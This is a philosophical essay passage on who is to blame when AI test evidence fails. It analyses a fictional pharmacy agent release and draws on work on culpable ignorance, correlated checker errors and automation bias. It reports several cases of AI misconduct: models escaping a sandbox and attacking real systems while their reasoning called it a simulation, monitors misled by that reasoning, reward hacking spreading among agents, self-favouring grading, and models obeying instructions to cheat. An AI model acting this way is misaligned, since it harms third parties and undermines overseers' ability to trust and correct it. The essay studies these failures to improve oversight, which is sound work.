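The mathematician W. K. Clifford began his essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) with a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old and has often needed repairs, and people have hinted that she may not be seaworthy. The owner considers paying for an overhaul but talks himself out of it. He tells himself that she has come through many storms, that Providence will look after the families on board, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders of dishonesty. By the time she sails, he sincerely believes that she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

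Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths even though the owner sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because his guilt depends on how he formed the belief, not on whether it was true.

The approver in the pharmacy case compares favorably with the shipowner, who suppressed his doubts and never paid for the overhaul. The approver had no particular doubts, and the company tested the agent in 2,000 trials. A closer comparison would be an owner who pays for a survey and receives a clean certificate, not knowing that the surveyor copied it from the ship's own log.

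The engineer is more like Clifford's shipowner, who set aside his doubts about his ship because it had survived earlier storms. She knew that she didn't understand part of the scoring code, but she set this aside because the code had worked on a handful of examples.

Clifford concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Later in the same essay, he allows people to believe a chemist about an experiment they will never perform, if they have reason to think that the chemist knows the subject and is telling the truth. It helps that other chemists can test the chemist's claims. If Clifford had required people to check everything themselves, no one could ever approve a complicated system.

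### Tracing the blame to an earlier failure

*Culpable Ignorance* (Holly Smith, 1983) divides cases of harm done through ignorance into two acts, a structure that later philosophers have mostly adopted. In the benighting act, someone fails to learn something they should have learned. In the unwitting act, they do harm because they don't know it. One of Smith's examples is a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by treating it with a high concentration of oxygen. A recent medical journal had described this danger, but the doctor had not read it.

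The doctor is clearly to blame for not reading the journal, but it is less clear whether he is also to blame for turning up the oxygen. When he turns it up, he is trying to help the baby, and nothing in his motives at that moment deserves criticism. Another doctor may have left the same journal unread and never met a patient who needed that treatment. If blame attaches only to the failure to read, the two doctors are equally blameworthy, even though only one of them injured a baby. Smith found it surprisingly hard to justify the common view that the injury makes the first doctor more blameworthy.

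In the running example, the engineer's benighting act was accepting code she didn't understand, and her unwitting act was passing on a false score sheet. Smith has in mind cases where the later harm falls within a risk the person knew they were taking. The engineer's case at least roughly meets this condition. She may not have thought about overdoses, but anyone who accepts scoring code without understanding it knows the scores may be wrong, and she knew what the scores were for.

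A benighting act is harder to find for the approver. Signing was the unwitting act, and the best candidate for the earlier failure is that the approver never asked how anyone had checked the scoring. But that was a failure only if the approver ought to have asked, and the approver did ask other questions and got reasonable answers. Smith's structure shows where to look for the approver's fault, but it doesn't settle whether there was one.

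### Rosen's regress

Gideon Rosen (2004), in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, thinks that tracing blame backwards in this way leads to a much more radical result. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is blameworthy for it only if they are blameworthy for the ignorance.
2. They are blameworthy for the ignorance only if it came from an earlier blameworthy failure to inform themselves.
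3. If they didn't realise at that earlier time that they ought to find out more, the failure was itself due to ignorance, and the first two steps apply to it again.
4. The series can end in blame only at a point where someone knowingly did what they believed, all things considered, they should not do.
5. Outsiders can hardly ever tell whether this happened, so they can hardly ever be confident that anyone is blameworthy.

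Philosophers call the act in the fourth step akrasia, or weakness of will. Rosen says it looks very much like other things, such as changing one's mind under pressure, though he doesn't deny that it occurs.

The engineer's case shows how difficult it can be to establish blame. On Rosen's view, she is blameworthy if she thought "I really ought to count the recordings" and then didn't bother. But she may have thought that a few examples were enough, or that missing the deadline would do more harm than a small risk of error. In either case, she did what seemed best to her at the time. Even a message to a colleague saying "I know I should check this properly" would not prove much, because people often write such things about tasks they have decided, on balance, to skip.

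On Rosen's view, the approver is almost certainly not blameworthy, because nothing suggests that they believed they ought to ask about the scoring and then chose not to.

William FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, denies that culpable ignorance must begin with a knowing wrong. He thinks ignorance is culpable if the person could reasonably have been expected to avoid or correct it, given their abilities and opportunities, and failed to do so because of a vice such as laziness, overconfidence, arrogance or lack of curiosity. The person need not have noticed the vice. FitzPatrick's example is Mr Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sees nothing wrong with how he does business. He has had plenty of chances to learn better, but his contempt for other people keeps him from taking them.

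Neil Levy (2009), in *Culpable Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, defends the regress against FitzPatrick. He argues that people can reasonably be expected to do only what they could have reasoned their way to from their existing beliefs. If an overconfident person sees no reason to check something, checking it would have been a matter of luck.

Levy's reply is somewhat persuasive about FitzPatrick's banker, whose mistake is about right and wrong. It is less persuasive about people in professional roles, because they usually have the beliefs they need. The engineer knew that tests can have bugs and that her job was to deliver correct scores. From this she could have concluded that she should count the recordings, or at least tell someone that she had not fully checked the code. The approver knew that the safety case rested on one number that other people had produced, and could easily have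 thought to ask how they produced it.

Rosen's conclusion is also hard to accept in full. It would leave outsiders unable to blame most careless drivers, who rarely think they ought to slow down. FitzPatrick's standard is closer to how people ordinarily judge one another and more useful here, although it is still difficult to decide what could "reasonably have been expected". For an approver, that depends mostly on when it is reasonable to rely on evidence one can't check.

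### Relying on a source one cannot check

In a modern approval, no approver could understand all the evidence. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) makes this point about science, using a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author had the time or the range of skills to do the whole experiment, so each had to trust the others. Hardwig concluded that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to think that someone else has that evidence. He thought it would sometimes be irrational to insist on judging for oneself.

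This helps the approver, but only if someone in the chain has the evidence. In the pharmacy case, the approver trusted the report because the test team stood behind it, the team trusted the engineer, and the engineer trusted the tool. Nobody in the chain understood how the code treated missing recordings. The approver may still have had good reason to believe that someone did, since engineers normally understand the code they accept. That belief was reasonable a few years ago, but it is less reasonable now that people routinely accept machine-written code after a quick trial.

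Some philosophers think an opaque tool can take the place of Hardwig's expert. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in trusting the output of an opaque medical AI system, provided there is good evidence that the system is reliable, such as validation against known cases and a history of successful use. They add that a justified belief in the output does not by itself justify acting on it, because a doctor must also consider what is at stake for the patient.

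In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asks what evidence a beginner can use to choose between experts. Besides the experts' own arguments, he considers their track records, their interests and biases, and whether other experts agree with them. An approver can check the same things about a tool, and also whether anyone has warned that tools of this kind go wrong.

A good track record is the most natural reason to trust a tool, but the record is reliable only if people count the failures accurately. If they never compare scores with recordings, scoring code that drops the failures will have a perfect record. The record may also come from easier work. A tool that writes correct code 99 times in 100 may do much worse on rare conditions such as missing data, which account for much of the danger despite making up a small part of the code.

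Anthropic's policy requires that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports have no financial interest in the company, and that their income and reputation not depend entirely on it and similar companies. The rule seems sensible, because even a careful outside review can be subject to conditions set by the company. When the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* discloses this and adds that METR wants to limit such control to redactions in future.

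An AI tool has no salary to protect, but its training may have rewarded it for satisfying a check instead of doing the task. Its reports can also depend on who will read them. When staff at Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about a serious incident during a test, it admitted possible harm more readily when they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. An approver normally receives the version written for readers, which may be less candid.

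### When a second check adds nothing

Goldman pointed out that agreement between experts may be very weak evidence. If a guru has a thousand followers who repeat whatever he says, the thousandth follower gives an outsider no new reason to believe it. Agreement between AI tools may be weak evidence for the same reason.

Suppose a company builds systems of which 2% are unsafe, and an AI tool tests each one before release. The tool misses 10% of the unsafe systems, and it clears 95% of the safe ones. The chance that a cleared system is unsafe is then

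(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0021

or about 0.21%. The test has cut the risk by roughly nine tenths.

The company now adds a second tool that is exactly as good as the first, and releases only the systems that both tools clear. How much this helps depends on whether the tools make the same mistakes. Their errors are independent if the second tool is equally likely to miss an unsafe system whether or not the first tool missed it. For 100,000 systems, the results would be as follows.

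| Checks passed | Unsafe systems cleared | Safe systems cleared | Chance that a cleared system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| One tool | 200 | 93,100 | 0.21% |
| Two tools with independent errors | 20 | 88,445 | 0.02% |
| Two tools, where the second misses half of what the first missed | 100 | 88,445 | 0.11% |
| Two tools with identical errors | 200 | 93,100 | 0.21% |

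An approver who reads that two tools have cleared a system can't tell whether the risk is 0.02% or more than nine times higher, because the two reports look the same in either case.

An approver who fails to find out whether the errors are independent is not always negligent. If the approver would accept any risk below 0.5%, the decision is the same either way, and the approver can assume the worst. If the limit is 0.1%, the decision depends on whether the errors are independent, and an approver who signs without asking has in effect guessed.

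The stakes matter as well. If the second tool makes the same errors as the first, replacing it with an independent one would prevent about one unsafe release in every 520 releases. If an unsafe release kills three people, and the company values a life at $10 million, the independent check is worth about $58,000 per release. That might be too much to spend on checking some products, but it would buy several weeks of an engineer's time. American judges have sometimes used similar arithmetic since 1947, when Learned Hand, in a case about a runaway barge, compared the burden of a precaution with the size and likelihood of the harm.

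The company can often check whether the two tools' errors are independent without much work. It could build 200 systems with known faults and give them to both tools. If each tool misses about 10% of faulty systems, the first should miss about 20. The second should miss about 2 of those 20 if the errors are independent, and all 20 if they are identical. This test works only for the kinds of fault that staff know how to plant, but it would show whether the second tool merely repeats the first one's errors.

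Old records also contain a hint that costs nothing. Two independent tools of this quality would disagree about roughly one system in ten, mostly because one of them had raised a false alarm. If two tools have hardly ever disagreed, the approver should suspect that the company has paid for one check twice. (Frequent disagreement proves less, because tools with different false alarms may still miss the same faults.)

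The pharmacy case belongs in the last row of the table because both reviews compared the report with the same score sheet. The approver's three favourable documents therefore amounted to one piece of evidence.

### Evidence that AI tools share errors

Tools can share errors because they work from the same data, as in the pharmacy case, or because they tend to make the same mistakes. Using a model from another company would help only with the second problem. Any competent model would have found that the pharmacy report matched the score sheet.

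Developers often use closely related models to test and to judge. For the main automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which an investigator model tried to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model scored the results. The investigators were Mythos 5, the direct predecessor of Mythos 5.1, and a variant of Mythos 5 with reduced safety training. Mythos 5 was also the judge.

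Anthropic has measured one way this might go wrong, a grader's bias towards Claude. It had Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, telling it sometimes that they came from Claude and sometimes from another company's model. Mythos 5.1 graded the same transcripts 0.1 points more leniently on a ten-point scale when it believed they were Claude's. Anthropic considers this difference quite low, but Mythos 5.1 was its first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind.

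A bias of a tenth of a point would seldom change a decision. It appeared in Mythos 5.1 but not in Mythos 5, the judge in this audit, so it matters more for later audits that might use Mythos 5.1 as the judge. But the experiment measured only the effect of a label. A judge could be unaffected by labels and still miss the same faults as related models because it was trained on similar data.

Choosing a model from another company does not guarantee a competent second check either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks were ordinary work, not safety reviews, and the result doesn't show that the models made the same mistakes, but it is a reason to include a person among the checkers.

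The clearest example of an error passing from one model to another is the cybersecurity incident that Anthropic's staff questioned Mythos 5 about. During a test that was supposed to have no internet access, the model reached the real internet and uploaded malicious software to a public site, while its written reasoning kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later tested new AI monitors on the record of the incident. The monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed it, because they relied on that reasoning and concluded that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. They did catch the other incidents Anthropic tried, and a separate set of monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

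People made much the same mistake. Anthropic at first told the public that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. The company now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. A checker, human or machine, who starts from the tested system's own account is not independent of that system.

Tools that start out independent can also lose that independence by working together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and cheating was forbidden. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked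 alone. When agents could open a shared record and saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

Catching cheats was not enough to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled as rejected by the reviewer. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one set of teams with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

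Not all the AI tools in these experiments failed together. The reviewer was very good at spotting cheats, and one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but writing test code is a programming task too. An approver who hears that five agents worked on an evaluation should ask whether they could read one another's work, because five agents that share a record may give little more assurance than one.

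Nobody has shown how often two AI tools miss the same dangerous fault in a real release, so an approver can't tell which row of the table applies. But there is enough evidence of shared errors that it is unreasonable for an approver to assume the tools fail independently without asking whether they do.

### Warnings that approvers already have

"The Ethics of Belief" by W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who was warned that his ship might not be seaworthy, talked himself out of his doubts, and let it sail to its loss with everyone aboard. He would have been much less guilty if nobody had ever questioned the ship. Likewise, how far ignorance excuses approvers depends on what other people have told them.

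Some of the warnings come from developers, such as Anthropic's advice to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. This warning is weaker than it may appear because it is about deliberate manipulation, at a future stage when AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. An approver could take it seriously and still not think of an ordinary bug.

In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it doubted that the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised them as tests and because they had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and an approver who has to decide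 before release doesn't have that evidence.

METR also had doubts about some of the evidence. None of the 16 employees surveyed ultimately thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, but five had first given a more positive answer. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments on hidden misbehaviour had methodological problems. These probably made the model look more capable than it was, so correcting them would have been reassuring, but METR concluded that other experiments were slightly more likely to have undetected problems too.

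Anthropic used an automated scan to look for training environments that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan failed to run on 4% of them, much as 2.9% of the recordings were missing in the pharmacy case. Anthropic's staff noticed the gap and looked at the unscanned environments themselves, which made METR much less worried. For important reviews of this kind, METR recommended using several different language models, ideally with people verifying their judgments, so that if one system missed something important, the miss would be noticed.

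Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which provided the test environments, had noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

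Anthropic found these incidents when its staff searched about 141,000 old test runs in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The search relied on AI agents and missed a further set of transcripts. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

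Anthropic's accounts differ slightly on who found the publicly disclosed incidents. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it says that external evaluators caught them, but in July it had credited its own review of old transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute certainly found one further case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. For an approver, who found the incidents matters less than the fact that the usual tests before release missed them.

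An approver at Anthropic almost certainly knew all of this. The approver in the running example works for a different company and, like Smith's doctor, could have read the relevant literature. It would be unreasonable to expect every manager who approves software to read METR's reviews, but someone who approves AI agents for hospitals has a duty to keep up with how tests of such agents fail, just as a doctor has a duty to keep up with treatments.

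### Who is excused in the pharmacy case

The engineer is not excused. She knew of a gap in her understanding and could easily have reported it, which is enough to blame her under FitzPatrick's standard. Only Rosen's standard would excuse her, and only if she never believed she ought to do more. The deadline still reduces her blame, and so does her limited say in how the company tests its products. If she had told her manager about the gap and the manager had left it out of the report, most of the blame would pass to the manager.

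The reviewers have less of an excuse than the approver, unless their instructions confined them to the text. They knew what they had compared, while the approver had to work it out from their reports.

Whether the approver is excused depends on what the reviewers' reports said and on what the approver knew about such tests. If the reviewers had written only that they had "verified the results", an approver could reasonably take this to mean that someone had looked at the trials, and would deserve little or no blame for believing it. Hardwig defended this kind of reliance on what others say they have done, and no organisation could work without it.

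Now suppose that the reviewers wrote, accurately, that the figures in the report matched the score sheet. The approver could then see that neither review went behind the score sheet, and that a perfect result in 2,000 trials rested on it alone. If the approver also knew that an AI tool had written the scoring code, and had heard of even one of the failures that Anthropic and METR have made public, a competent person in that position would have asked whether anyone had watched the trials. Failing to ask was then negligent, although less so than accepting the code, because the engineer knew about a particular gap and the approver only had reason to look for one. (People are also inclined to trust a machine's advice too much, which may explain the failure better than it excuses it.)

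Whether an approver can be blamed also depends on when they approved the release. In 2023, few approvers would have had reason to think that a machine had written the test code and nobody had fully read it. By the end of 2026, an approver at a company that builds AI agents should assume this unless told otherwise.

The approver could also have asked the right question and received a false answer. If the head of the test team had said that people had checked the recordings, without knowing whether they had, the approver would have done what anyone could reasonably expect. The head of the test team would then be to blame for the approver's ignorance.

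## How people act, and whom others blame, when a machine advises

Everyone in the pharmacy chain accepted something that a tool had produced or passed, and nobody checked further. Psychologists call this automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. People may follow a machine's bad advice, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If nearly everyone does this, it is harder to argue that it was reasonable to expect better of an approver.

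### Relying on a machine that is wrong

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first 10 suggestions seem to have reassured the radiologists much as a handful of correct examples reassured the engineer who accepted the scoring code.

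*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

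The physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the physicians given bad advice scored about 28 points lower on the cases where it was wrong.

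Code review is closer to what happened in the pharmacy chain. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs in which the researchers had hidden typical faults. When developers started from a review by ChatGPT, they kept 89% of the issues it raised and tended to comment on the places in the code it had already flagged, whereas developers working without help commented on much more varied places. The AI review did not help developers find more of the serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) adds that such reviews led developers to find more minor issues but did not save time or make them more confident.

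An AI review can therefore do some harm even if everything in it is true, because it draws attention to some things and away from others. In the pharmacy case, the AI reviewer compared the draft with the team's messages and the stored scores. Anyone guided by the review would have rechecked the wording and the figures.

In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers worried that relying too much on AI makes code reviews shallower. The developers surveyed had useful strategies for the other serious problems they reported, such as imprecise comments, but none for this one.

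Some studies have found much less overreliance, or even the opposite. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice from an AI system than to accept incorrect advice. However, the experiment tested only whether people follow bad advice, whereas in the pharmacy case people missed what the machine had missed.

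Many of the experiments that found automation bias used people with little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no evidence of bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Where similar studies did find bias, it was much weaker.

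*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in ordinary medical practice in which some specialists received help from a chatbot before their consultations. A classifier could hardly tell their clinical notes from those of specialists who had no such help, so they probably weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The trial did not test whether they would have caught a planted error.

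Professionals doing familiar work are probably less credulous than the laboratory figures suggest. How hard the machine's advice is to check seems to matter a lot. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Both factors may have been present in the pharmacy case, where checking the scores meant opening a different set of files and the people in the chain worked for a company that builds AI agents.

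In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Earlier research suggested that people can't do the oversight these policies demand. Green therefore concludes that the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and software vendors avoid accountability, which shifts to the front-line staff who use the algorithm. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review that evidence.

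The newer studies of experts suggest that "can't" is too strong, but Green is right to put the burden of proof on the organisation. A company that defends a release by pointing to its human reviewers is making a claim about what those reviewers can detect, and it should have tested that claim.

### Acting through a machine or alongside other people

Giving instructions to an AI tool can also change how people behave. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran a version of a standard honesty test with 597 people. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and were paid one cent for each point they reported, so they could profit by lying. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest.

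The other participants had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to state a rule for each possible roll, such as what to report after a 2. This fell to about 50% when they chose a set of examples to train the machine on, and to about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were nearly the same.

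People thus cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without having to spell it out. The machine itself seems to have mattered less than the form of the instruction. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not ask it of machines significantly more often than of people. (In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, they asked slightly more of it from machines.)

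The larger difference was in how often the agents obeyed. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four AI models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60% to 95%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did. Newer models may behave differently.

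Nobody in the pharmacy chain cheated, so these results don't explain what went wrong there. They are more relevant to a manager who tells an AI agent to get the safety tests passing by Friday. That instruction is a lot like the dial. The agent may find a method that the manager would never have asked for explicitly and that a human contractor might have refused to use. Giving a vague instruction would not excuse a manager who could foresee this. In the experiment, people who turned the dial to profit were as responsible for the false reports as people who wrote "always report 6", provided they understood what the machine would do.

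The study by Köbis and colleagues is good evidence about how people act when they delegate to a machine. It provides very little evidence about whether they cheat because delegating makes them feel less responsible. The researchers asked participants about moral emotions, but the answers had no clear interpretation.

The evidence about feelings of responsibility is better for groups. Jiang and Naumov used the term "diffusion of responsibility" for cases where two or more people could each have prevented a harm, but psychologists use it for people's tendency to feel less responsible, and often do less, when others could act instead. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and then hear one of the group apparently have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31%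 of those who thought four others were also listening.

A 2017 experiment by Frederike Beyer and colleagues studied the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling the results of one's actions. Participants decided when to act to limit a loss of points, either alone or with another player who could act instead, and then rated how much control they had felt over the result. They felt less control over the results of their own actions when the other player was there, even though it was always obvious who had caused each result. Their brain activity also showed a weaker response to the results, so the participants were probably not just making excuses afterwards.

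These participants felt less responsible but were no less so, because their actions caused the result, whether or not somebody else might have acted first. Each of Darley and Latané's students was able to get help, however many others were listening. A reviewer might sincerely feel that the real decision lay with the approver, and the approver might sincerely feel that the reviewers had already made it, but both would be wrong about what they could have done.

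Psychological pressure can affect how much blame someone deserves. If most people would have failed in the same circumstances, one person's failure is weaker evidence of carelessness. But people can prepare for a tendency they know about. Tired drivers can't help reacting slowly, yet others blame them for setting out tired, and blame an employer who gave them an impossible timetable. Textbooks have covered automation bias for decades, so a company that builds AI agents has little excuse for planning its reviews without accounting for it.

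### Whom outsiders blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator can play a similar role when an automated system fails. The operator may take most of the blame despite having had only limited control, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

One of Elish's cases is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber car struck in Arizona in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The car, a modified Volvo, had automatic braking that would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber's software switched this off whenever it was driving. The remaining safeguard was the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Research on pilots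 had long shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly from a machine they have been monitoring. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the driver.

The legal outcome was similar. Fortune (2019) reported that a prosecutor had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Newsday (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

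Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat, however. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) noted that federal safety investigators had named her own failure as the main cause. Prosecutors accused her of being distracted by her phone, though she denied having used it. If she was distracted, she deserved some of the blame. What supports Elish's argument is the contrast with the people who had turned off the brakes and designed a job that few could do well. They had at least as much control over the risk, and the criminal case was not about them. (Likewise, the only individual whom prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX was a pilot, not a manager.)

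Elish does not claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it. Crumple zones are more likely after a sudden, highly publicised accident, when journalists need an explanation before the investigators have one.

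Blame for the pharmacy deaths could fall on the approver or on someone else. If the deaths became news at once, the nearest human would be the pharmacist on duty at the hospital, who might have to explain why nobody noticed that the dose limit was off. The approver signed two months earlier in a different organisation. An approver is therefore less likely to be the crumple zone than to be protected by one, at least until somebody asks how the agent came to be used in the hospital.

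Elish's argument rests on a few well-known accidents. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested a similar idea in five experiments. Participants read about a car with two drivers, each of which could be a human or a machine. One drove, and the other monitored and could override the first. The car killed a pedestrian, and participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. When a driver was a machine, they rated either the car or the company that made it.

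When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When both had made mistakes, they rated the human as more to blame. The difference was about 17 points in the first two studies (786 and 382 participants) and about 11 points in a study that used realistic newspaper articles, but only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, but its size clearly varies between studies.

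People may be right to blame the human more. If machines can't deserve blame, as most philosophers in this debate believe, then a human who errs alongside one should get more of it. But when a machine was driving and made the first mistake, its side also got less blame if a human was monitoring it (57 points) than if a second machine was (68 points), even though the driving machine did the same thing in both stories. This is more troubling. If a human who fails to intervene reduces the blame on the machine's side, a company may have a reason to put a person in the loop even if that person has little chance of catching anything.

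Those participants judged an operator in a car. A radiologist who receives an AI system's opinion and then gives their own is more like an approver. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 mock jurors read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or, in a second case, a lung cancer. Some read that no AI was involved, some that an AI system had found the abnormality, and some that the AI had missed it too.

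Jurors judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality more harshly if an AI system had found it, and more leniently if the system had missed it too, although the radiologist's mistake was the same in every version of the case. In one comparison, 72.9% judged against the radiologist when the AI system had found the abnormality, according to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI system if they learned how often the system was wrong.

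The jurors' reasoning makes some sense. A warning that someone ignored is evidence that they should have known, and a second opinion that agreed with them makes their mistake look more reasonable. Information about errors matters because it is less careless to dismiss an alarm that is often false.

But the jurors' leniency could easily be misplaced in the pharmacy case. A jury might well go easier on the approver because the AI reviewer had called the report accurate, even though the reviewer had relied on the same score sheet as everyone else. If the approver had instead overruled a vague and mistaken objection from the AI reviewer, and the agent had later killed patients for an unrelated reason, the approver would probably have been in more trouble. An approver who understands this has a selfish motive to follow the tool whatever it recommends.

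A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's procedure affected the verdict, using 282 participants. Nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. Jurors apparently took the second look as a sign of diligence. It may be one for a radiologist, because the bleed is visible on the scan, but an approver could read the pharmacy report ten times and find nothing wrong with it.

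### What carries over to a release decision

None of these experiments studied people who approve the release of AI systems, so any conclusion about approvers is an inference from other kinds of work. The inference is stronger for the engineer and the reviewers, because they did much the same tasks as the developers in the code review experiment and they had access to information that would have exposed the mistake.

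An approver is usually senior, and in the mammogram study experience reduced the effect of bad advice, presumably because the radiologists could read the mammogram themselves and see that the suggestion was wrong. But an approver with 30 years in the industry who receives only a summary can't use that experience in the same way. The approver's decision was hardly automation bias in the strict sense, because nothing in the report contradicted the 2,000 passes. Experience would have helped mainly by prompting the approver to ask what the figure was based on.

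Approvers may also have days to decide, whereas the physicians in Pakistan had an average of about 12 minutes per case. Extra time helps only if people use it to look at something new, and research on whether it reduces reliance on the machine is inconsistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that people relied on automation more under time pressure in some experiments and less in others.

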